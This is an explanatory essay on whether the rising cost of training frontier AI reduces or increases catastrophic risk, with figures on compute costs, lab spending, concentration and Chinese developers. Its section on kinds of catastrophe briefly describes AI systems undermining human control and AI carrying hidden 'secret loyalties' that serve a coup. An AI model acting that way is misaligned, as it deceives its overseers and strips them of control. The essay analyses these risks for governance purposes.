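# Does the rising cost of training AI reduce or increase catastrophic risk?

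## The question and what it depends on

The cost of training the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models rises several-fold each year, while the cost of matching any particular earlier model falls. People who work on AI governance disagree about how the rising cost affects the risk of a catastrophe. Some expect it to reduce the risk because fewer organisations will be able to build the most dangerous systems, and a small number of organisations is easier to monitor and bind by agreement. Others expect it to increase the risk because the outcome would then depend on a few organisations that could fail, race one another or seize power.

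The computing for a leading training run already costs about $500 million, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, that training costs are growing 3.5-fold each year.

### Training, compute and the frontier

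An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these weights automatically. A program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with further training, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

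Compute is the computing work that all this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one addition or multiplication, and they use the same word for the chips that do the work. A common estimate of the compute in a training run is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of text fragments the model trains on. Double the size of the model and double the text, and the compute goes up fourfold.

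More compute has made models more capable because it lets them have more weights, which can hold more patterns, and train on more text, which gives them more patterns to find. The gains have been regular enough for researchers to plot them as "scaling laws". Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test that covers many academic subjects. Among the best models of their day, training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. Across the whole sample, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to about 69. Each further gain of this kind therefore costs a multiple of the last one, which is a large part of why training costs grow as they do.

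A model's exam score is only a rough guide to what it could do in the world, and an even rougher guide to how dangerous it is. The sample also ends in March 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements had come increasingly from the refining stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Both use compute too, though the second adds more to the cost of running a model than to the cost of training it.

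The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be unremarkable now. A frontier lab is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models at the frontier or within a few months of it.

Most frontier labs keep their weights private and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, where the lab can refuse requests and block users. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Open weights let researchers and poorer organisations build on work they could never have paid for. They also let anyone remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

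### Three kinds of catastrophe

"AI catastrophe" covers events that have little in common, and a change that prevents one may do nothing about another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. If researchers learned how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, that would remove one catastrophic risk, but someone could still use an obedient system to do something terrible. The number of organisations able to build advanced AI affects the risk of each kind of catastrophe differently.

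Loss of control is a catastrophe in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. According to Bengio and colleagues, it requires that the systems be capable of undermining human control, that they tend to use that capability, and that people have deployed them where they have the opportunity to do so. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome.

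One careless developer could be enough here, so the number of developers matters in the way the number of lottery tickets does. If each of n developers has an independent chance p of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each developer independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that at least one does so is then 2 per cent with one developer and nearly 10 per cent with five. But each developer's chance probably depends on how many developers there are. More rivals may push each developer to hurry, which raises the chance, or may expose one another's mistakes, which lowers it. Developers who copy each other's methods also won't fail independently.

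Misuse is a catastrophe that people cause deliberately with the help of AI, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The risk of misuse depends on how many people have access to a dangerous capability, and a single lab with a popular product can give access to a very large number of them. It also depends on the number of developers, because each one decides which safeguards to use and whether to release its weights, and an attacker can choose the most permissive developer.

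In a power grab, a small group uses AI to seize lasting, unaccountable power. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, says in *AI-enabled coups* that the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt one. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. A leader with a workforce of loyal AI systems would not need those people. Forethought also warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities a coup requires.

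Here extra developers look more like protection. A lab with comparable systems can detect hidden loyalties in a rival's AI, or help a government resist an attempt to seize power. More labs do mean more people in a position to make such an attempt, but each would face other labs with similar capabilities.

Some dangers fit none of these three descriptions. *Against racing to AGI* describes one in which every AI system does what its user wants, but competition leads people to hand over so much to AI that humans gradually lose control of society. This danger depends on competition across the whole economy, and perhaps not much on how many labs can afford a frontier training run.

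### Two arguments from the same fact

The argument that rising cost lowers risk goes like this:

1. The cost of training a frontier model keeps rising, beyond what most organisations can raise.
2. So fewer organisations can train one.
3. Dangerous capabilities appear first in frontier models.
4. A few labs race less, agree more easily and are easier to watch than many.
5. So fewer dangerous systems get built without proper care, and the risk of catastrophe falls.

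Racing, in this argument, means developing faster, or less safely, than the labs would jointly choose, for fear of losing to a rival.

Each step has its defenders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new governing institutions, argues that if the costs of computing clusters and models keep climbing to hundreds of billions of dollars, that trend alone will put frontier training "into a tiny number of hands". In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the largest spenders on compute to encounter most dangerous capabilities first. They conclude that overseeing those spenders would address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". On racing, *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that a sole developer would face no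 competition that might tempt it to skimp on safety.

That last observation is about one developer, but the argument only works if it holds for a few. It might not, because two closely matched labs could race harder than ten with a clear leader.

The argument that rising cost raises risk shares the beginning and then turns the other way:

1. The cost of training a frontier model keeps rising, so fewer organisations can train one.
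2. Each remaining lab's mistakes then affect a larger share of the most capable AI in the world, and fewer outsiders have the means to find them.
3. The remaining labs, or whoever controls them, hold capabilities that nobody else can match.
4. So one failure does more damage, power gathers in fewer hands, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

On mistakes, Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that "Safety is error correction." In Konwinski's account, medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions, and most of those people are shut out when only a handful of private companies have frontier AI. The argument about power rests on the fear of a power grab and on a worry, described by 80,000 Hours, that even without a coup a small group could end up making all the important decisions about the future through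 wealth or control over what people know.

A person can fear both competition and concentrated power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on the judgements of 272 experts, lists "competitive dynamics" and "power centralization" as separate risks. Its definition of the second concerns unequal benefits and social inequality, which is milder than a power grab. Still, reducing both risks is hard, because the obvious way to reduce competition is to have fewer competitors, which could centralize power.

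Both arguments can also be right. As the number of labs shrinks, misuse might become less likely and a power grab more likely. Judging the overall effect would then require estimates of how likely each catastrophe was to begin with and how bad it would be.

### The objection that capabilities spread anyway

Both arguments assume that if few organisations can afford a capability, few will have it. This is true of the frontier at any given moment, but much less true of a particular capability, because better chips and methods keep cutting the cost of reaching it. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of these improvements. The access effect is that more organisations can afford a given level of performance over time. The performance effect is that each organisation gets more performance for its money. Rich labs therefore stay ahead, while the organisations behind them reach the level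 of performance those labs had earlier.

Followers can also take shortcuts by downloading an open-weight model, stealing a private one, or using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The lag is the time between the first model to reach a capability and a follower's model that matches it. If the lag is short, a small group of frontier labs will be the only one with a dangerous capability only briefly, and any agreement among them will protect the world only briefly too, unless they use the time to prepare defences.

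The objection affects some parts of the two arguments more than others. Somebody who wants to make a weapon needs a model that is good enough, even if a better one exists elsewhere. For misuse, the falling cost of a fixed capability may therefore matter more than the rising cost of the frontier. A group that wants to seize power needs an advantage over everybody who would resist, so the gap between leader and followers matters more than the level either has reached. Loss of control is harder to classify. If the danger begins at some fixed level of capability, every follower who reaches that level adds a chance of disaster. If only the most advanced systems of the day could outmanoeuvre the defences of the day, the danger continues to come from the leaders.

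### Fewer than what?

"Fewer labs" is half of a comparison, and people who disagree about it often have different other halves in mind.

The natural way to judge what high costs have done so far is to compare today's field with the larger one that might exist if frontier training were cheap, with dozens of companies, universities and governments taking part. Today's field can also be compared with a smaller one, with perhaps two or three labs left after some more years of rising costs, or with a single project. Risk need not rise or fall steadily as the number of labs shrinks. A drop from thirty labs to five might make an agreement possible while leaving plenty of rivals to check one another, whereas a drop from five to one removes both the need for an agreement and the rivals.

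The single project has been studied most closely. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, examines what would happen if Western governments merged their countries' AGI efforts. It considers the effects on racing, the security of model weights and the concentration of power. It describes the overall effect as very unclear, with a best guess that merging would probably do net harm by concentrating power.

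That study applies only partly to rising costs, for two reasons. First, it concerns one *Western* project, so China remains a rival, and Forethought thinks a merger might well provoke China to speed up. A monopoly inside one country can therefore leave the most dangerous race running. Second, the study concerns a merger that a government plans. The planners could in principle build in checks and balances, require the project to sell access widely and limit its ties to the state, though Forethought doubts that such limits would hold once the project was powerful. When cost alone reduces the number of labs, nobody designs the result, and the labs that remain are the ones that could raise the money.

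## What frontier training costs and why the cost rises

The cost of a frontier model can mean the cost of the final training run, all spending on the model's development, or the lab's entire compute bill. These sums can differ by a factor of ten or more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, out of about $5 billion spent on R&D compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work.

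Even the $5 billion excludes researchers' pay and the price of data, which are part of development cost. It also excludes the compute a lab needs for inference, which means running its finished models for customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and another $2.7 billion on inference.

Which figure matters depends on who is paying. A lab trying to be the first to reach a new capability has to pay for false starts as well as the run that works. A follower who learns which ideas worked might avoid much of that expense. If so, followers should use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. Denain and Wu checked this against two smaller Chinese developers that had published their accounts. MiniMax fits the prediction, having used 23 per cent for final runs compared with OpenAI's 10 per cent.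 Z.ai used 12 per cent, which is close to OpenAI's share. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

### Putting a price on a training run

Labs seldom publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) does this for 41 models, each among the top ten by training compute at its release.

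Their main method treats chips the way an accountant treats a delivery van. The chips outlast the run, so the run should bear only the value they lose while it lasts. They lose value mainly because newer chips do more computing for the same money. On Cottier and colleagues' figures, a chip keeps about 72 per cent of its value after a year. The hardware cost of a run is then roughly

V × (H ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

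where V is the value of one chip at the start of the run, including its share of servers and networking, and H is the number of chip-hours (chips multiplied by hours). There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chip is losing value when the run begins. Take 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each, figures invented for illustration, and run them for 100 days. That makes 24 million chip-hours and a hardware cost of about $26 million, although the chips cost $300 million to buy. Electricity comes on top, but it averaged only 9 per cent of the total.

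For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the method gives a cost of $40 million. The hardware cost about $800 million. A lab can spread that sum over many training runs and years of serving customers, but the lab, or a cloud company that rents it the chips, has to come up with the money before the first run begins. The larger figure is therefore probably the better guide to who can afford to train a frontier model.

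As a check, Cottier and colleagues also multiplied chip-hours by public cloud prices. This roughly doubled the estimates, because labs usually pay less by owning their chips or negotiating private deals, but the estimated costs grew at almost the same rate. For four models, they estimated the full cost of development. Counting experiments and failed attempts brought GPT-4's hardware cost to about $90 million. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the four models' development costs.

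In those estimates, developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was about ten. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Denain and Wu counted all of OpenAI's research, not just the work towards one model. Still, it suggests that the price of a final run may badly understate the cost of reaching the frontier.

Across the 41 models, training cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Cottier and colleagues extended that trend from GPT-4 and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

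With a month to go, no run with a documented estimate has reached that level. The largest known run is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, released it in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. It puts the cost at $490 million, whether calculated from a rental rate of about $2 an hour or from depreciation plus electricity. The match is only weak support for the figure, because both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, which rests on vague public statements by xAI. A chart by Poleg in *The price of the frontier*, which follows Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, also puts the record in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

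The most expensive training run so far probably cost more than the $490 million documented for Grok 4. For many recent models, Epoch AI has had to estimate the training compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and for some it could give no figure. The hardware for a much bigger run exists. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, and could in principle repeat the Grok 4 run in a week. If the cost of the largest run has grown 3.5-fold a year since Grok 4, it is now nearly $3 billion. That is an extrapolation from a single model, so $490 million remains the best documented figure. A record between $1 billion and $3 billion seems more likely, but nobody outside the labs can confirm it.

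### Buying more compute or paying more for it

The cost of a run is the compute it uses divided by the compute that a dollar buys. Epoch AI's figures for November 2026 have the training compute of frontier language models growing 5-fold a year, and the price-performance of AI chips growing 1.49-fold. Cost should therefore grow by a factor of

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

each year, which is close to the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI reports. An exact match would be surprising, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, did the same sum for Fortune (2024) with the numbers of the time: compute grew fourfold and efficiency 1.3-fold, so cost roughly tripled. The growth rate that Cottier and colleagues found is lower, partly because their data go back to 2016 and partly because they had to guess what Google's in-house chips cost. Without those chips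 their figure rises to about 3.

Frontier training is getting more expensive even though computing is getting cheaper, because training compute doubles about every five months, while the computing a dollar buys takes 20 months to double.

When costs rise because the leading developers buy more computing, nobody else loses anything in absolute terms. An organisation that spends $10 million on chips each year gets about 49 per cent more computing than the year before. It falls further behind the frontier but can do more than it could before, which raises the risk of misuse.

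A higher price per unit of compute, by contrast, makes it more expensive to match an old model as well as to train a new one. If chips become scarce, or a government taxes them or restricts their export, the same $10 million buys less compute. Expensive chips could therefore help keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands, which bigger training runs at the frontier won't do.

AI chips became more expensive to rent in 2026 even as the technology improved. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the rise in the hourly price of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training, at about 30 per cent, and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. After such a rise, a fixed budget rents about 23 per cent less time on the same chip. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that better chips and software were cutting the cost of computing, but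 usage was growing faster still, and even record investment did not meet the demand. Both trends can occur together because each new generation of chips does more for the money, while customers bid up the rent on whatever is available today.

Scarcity doesn't affect everyone equally, though. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit in the second. In its stock-market filing, the company blamed this mainly on a $2 billion charge for matching donations and on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also disclosed about $895 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*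 (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the expensive short-term rentals help explain why Anthropic wants to lock in so much capacity. A university or start-up that rents by the month can't avoid the higher prices this way. A shortage could therefore slow everyone down and still widen the gap between the leaders and the rest, and the risk of a power grab depends on that gap.

Export controls make compute more expensive for labs in the countries they target. They could also make it slightly cheaper elsewhere by removing those labs from the market.

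### What the labs spend

A single training run is small compared with these contracts. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That quarter's spending exceeded the $8.945 billion total for the first half of the year, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as triple the previous year's spending.

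Much of this money pays for inference, which earns revenue, so total spending overstates the cost of training a frontier model. But that revenue helps pay for research, and a newcomer without customers would have to raise all of its money from investors.

The cost of buildings and machines is another barrier. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes, costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The up-front sum would pay for more than 75 training runs the size of Grok 4's. A lab can avoid it by renting, as Anthropic and OpenAI mostly do, if it can persuade someone else to build the data centre.

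### Will cost slow the frontier down?

Training costs cannot multiply by 3.5 every year for long. Eventually developers will be unable to afford the increase, and the largest training runs will have to grow more slowly. This slowdown could lower the risk of loss of control without any law or agreement, because researchers would have longer to study each generation of systems before the next one arrived. It could also leave more time to prepare defences against misuse.

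Slower growth in training compute might gain considerable time. At today's fivefold yearly growth, training compute increases a hundredfold in just under three years. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing, the same increase would take five years. If spending on the largest run stopped rising, and runs grew only because chips improved, the increase would take more than eleven years.

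Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that a slowdown in the growth of AI labs' compute is only a few years away. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute grew about threefold. A lab can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, but not once it has most of them. If two labs together hold 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and their share grows by a third each year, they will hold about 80 per cent after five years. From then on they can expand only as fast as the world makes chips. Keeping up fourfold growth would require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if investment only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or 7 to 8 per cent of the world's current annual output.

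Epoch AI concludes that frontier labs will have to slow their compute growth, dominate the AI industry, or both. A slowdown would allow more time for safety work. If labs dominated the industry without slowing down, they would create the danger of concentrated power without that benefit.

Epoch AI makes an exception in its argument for the case where AI dramatically accelerates economic growth, which could let investment keep doubling. Cost would then fail to slow AI development just when AI had become powerful enough to transform the economy, and when losing control of it would presumably be most dangerous.

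Lenders have not yet held back spending on AI compute. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, of which $34.5 billion pays for machines built around Google's chips. A company that exists only for this deal borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the machines, and the chip company Broadcom, which gains from the sale, covers most of any remaining loss. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the debt but wanted 8.5 per cent on the riskiest $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't guarantee. Epoch AI infers that financing is unlikely to be the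 first limit on frontier compute.

That inference comes from one unusual borrower. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the first five months of 2026, and a lab with ordinary growth might get much worse terms. The arrangement also depends on large technology companies whose spare cash is shrinking. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months, so financing may well become a limit later.

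Debt can also discourage a lab from delaying training. The lab must pay rent on chips whether or not it trains anything with them, and the chips lose more than a quarter of their value each year. A lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments would lose a lot of money by waiting, even if its own researchers asked for more time.

Slower growth in compute also does not mean equally slow growth in capability. Labs keep finding methods that get more out of the same compute, and AI systems now help with the search. According to Rijo, Anthropic warns in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If AI speeds up the search, frontier capability could keep growing quickly with fewer new chips. But the search also needs compute. Experiments and other exploratory work already use most of the research compute at the companies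 Denain and Wu examined, so a chip shortage would slow some of this progress too.

The remaining worry is that a slowdown would end in a sudden catch-up. If spending on the largest training run stayed flat for three years, better chips alone would make the run about 3.3 times bigger, whereas the present trend would make it 125 times bigger. A lab that then found the money to return to the trend would make a 38-fold jump in one step. Safety researchers would have no intermediate systems to learn from, so the time they had gained might be worth less than it seemed.

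The likelihood of a sudden jump in training scale depends on why the labs slowed down. If they couldn't afford bigger runs, they can't afford a jump either, and the frontier advances gradually as chips improve. Epoch AI expects this kind of gradual change and sees no reason to predict a "wall", since even flat investment would keep adding to the world's stock of chips for years. A jump would require the obstacle to disappear quickly, which could happen if a government decided to pay or a lab took chips away from its customers and put them all into one run. There would be plenty of chips to take, since the Grok 4 run used less than 0.2% of the computing that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could do in a year. A sudden catch-up is more likely after a pause by law or agreement than after a slowdown caused by cost, because the money to resume would still be available when the pause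 ended.

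## How many organisations are near the frontier

The number of organisations able to train a frontier model grew at first, even as the price of a frontier training run kept rising. Both arguments about rising cost assume that this number shrinks. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of competition between AI developers, Korinek and Vipra (2024) recall that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead over every other model in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

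Those 16 labs were not all at the frontier, because the frontier had moved too. The count comes from a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. A difference of Δ points between two models' scores means that the higher-scoring model wins with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model scored 1340 in November 2024, compared with 1186 for the original GPT-4, so it would have beaten GPT-4 about 71 per cent of the time. It would have beaten the best model from Anthropic, the fourth-placed lab, only 58 per cent of the time, so the top four labs were nearly level. The other twelve trailed them, some closely, but had outscored the original GPT-4, which was then 20 months old.

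### What to count

The number of labs near the frontier today depends on how far behind the leaders a lab can be and still count. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the top two models on its capabilities index come from Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be behind those two at coding with AI agents but "definitely not out of the race". If a lag of seven months is allowed, the Chinese developer Z.ai also counts, at least in cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model six to seven months behind the best closed models.

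Counting organisations by compute gives a different list. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five labs used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
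| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

Five labs meet a threshold of half a million. Three meet a threshold of one million, with Meta just below it, but the uncertainty intervals are wide enough that the true number could be two or four.

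Shares avoid the need for a threshold. The effective number of actors is

N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is one actor's share of the total. Four labs with a quarter each give an effective number of 4. If one lab has 70 per cent and three others have 10 per cent each, the effective number is only 1.9, because the large lab dominates. Competition authorities use the same sum of squares to judge whether a merger would leave a market too concentrated.

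The effective number for the five labs in the table is about 4.5, so they are not far from equal. Uncertainty about any one lab doesn't change the result much. Putting Google DeepMind at the top of its range and leaving the others at their medians lowers it to 4.1. Leaving out smaller developers matters more. Adding ten hypothetical labs with 100,000 H100-equivalents each would raise it to 6.0.

These counts suit different risks. Misuse needs only a model that is good enough, so a count like Korinek and Vipra's 16 is more relevant to it than a list of leaders. The effective number is a better guide to the risk of a power grab because it reflects how evenly matched the labs are. Either could be the right measure for loss of control.

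### The compute that frontier labs don't use

The five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if the delay was three months and 12 million if it was six. The labs' medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of 16 million and about half of 12 million.

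Some of the remaining chips run open-weight models or belong to less prominent language-model developers. Others are used for video recommendations, advertising, robotics, biology and image generation. Epoch AI also says it knows little about Microsoft's and Amazon's in-house frontier work, which could be large. So enough chips for several more frontier labs already exist, though their owners have other uses for them.

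That may not last. If the top two labs keep outgrowing the industry, as in Epoch AI's illustration, they could hold about 80 per cent of the world's AI compute within five years. The effective number for the whole world would then be at most about 3, even if thousands of small users shared the rest. Epoch AI calls the illustration naïve, but Anthropic and OpenAI did outgrow the industry in 2025, and Epoch AI expects both to take a larger share.

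Counting chip owners gives yet another number, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include rival labs.

### Chinese developers

No Chinese developer is among Epoch AI's five, in large part because of a shortage of chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study using satellite images, estimates that Huawei's flagship AI data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts 81,000 H100-equivalents there and projects 141,000 by early 2028. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another Chinese site, possibly for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has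 123,000 and could reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027.

Better Chinese chips will help Chinese developers only slowly. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one does less. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre, but TechNode (2026) reports that they are for running models and that DeepSeek has no current plans to train on them. However, the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights entirely on Chinese chips (Fortune, 2026).

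Chinese firms also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, estimates this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is roughly what Meta's lab alone used at the end of 2025. The forecast may be too high because, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the US government and American labs moved in November to stop chip smuggling, renting abroad and distillation.

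The gap between Chinese and American AI companies is wider in revenue than in investment. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) projects $139 billion of Chinese spending on AI infrastructure this year, against about $800 billion in the United States. According to Epoch AI, six leading Chinese firms together earn about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives Rhodium's estimates of annualized revenue: $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI, $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, and between $0.5 billion and $1.8 billion each for Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek. The effective number of companies by revenue is 2.3, meaning that revenue is as concentrated among these eight as it would be among 2.3 companies of equal size. This excludes Google,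 whose income from AI models is hard to separate from the rest of its business.

Revenue understates how widely people use Chinese models, though. Most of these developers release their weights, so other companies can sell access to the same model. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* summarises Epoch AI's research on Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash, released in August 2026. Within a day of the release, 12 other companies were offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In 20 days Z.ai's share of the model's use there fell from 88 to 22 per cent, even as total use grew. Similarly, only about 8 per cent of customers' spending on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek.

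Chinese labs matter more for misuse than their income suggests, because their models reach many people through companies the labs don't control. But income pays for the next training run, and most of it is going to other companies.

### Entries and exits

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three highest-ranked models in the world. Korinek and Vipra cite this as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough. Other companies were leaving the frontier. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think these takeovers happened in large part because the market could support fewer and fewer developers.

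In China, several of the start-ups known as "AI Tigers" have also stopped developing their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, according to Caixin Global (2025). Z.ai, then called Zhipu, kept developing its own despite losing 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million. A JPMorgan analyst quoted by Digital Today says China's "hundred-model war" is giving way to a small group of leaders. Yet The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large companies from other parts of the technology industry, apparently Xiaomi, Meituan and the games company miHoYo, starting to build their own models.

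The companies that gave up were mostly start-ups that depended on investors' money. Many of the newcomers are backed by a profitable business or a very rich owner. So far, rising cost seems to have changed who takes part more than how many do. Investors will still back some challengers. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek is raising at least $12 billion, with support from the Chinese technology company Tencent.

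In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, though it remained near the frontier itself. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Moving that many from xAI to Anthropic in the table above would lower the effective number of labs from 4.5 to 4.2. This consolidation would not show up in a simple count of labs, which would still be five. The shift may not be permanent, since xAI is expanding Colossus 2 and could take back its chips when the contract allows.

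### Cost, talent, chips or demand

Korinek and Vipra argue that the field might shrink, partly because of economies of scale. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, and serving each extra user is cheap by comparison, so a lab with more customers has a lower average cost per customer. The same model can also write code, edit text and answer medical questions, so a lab doesn't need to train a separate one for each market.

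A simplified version of their argument shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that all labs together earn M a year after paying to run their models, and that each has to spend F a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support at most

M ÷ F

labs. If F grows 3.5-fold a year while M stays the same, a market with room for twelve labs has room for only one after two years. If M grows as fast as F, the number doesn't have to change. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not tell which would grow faster.

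Since then the market has grown faster than the cost of training. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $105 billion in August 2026. That is a 16-fold increase in about 20 months, during which training costs growing 3.5-fold a year would have risen eightfold. Revenue is only a stand-in for M, because it includes the money spent on serving customers, but these figures give little support to the idea that the market has become too small for several frontier labs.

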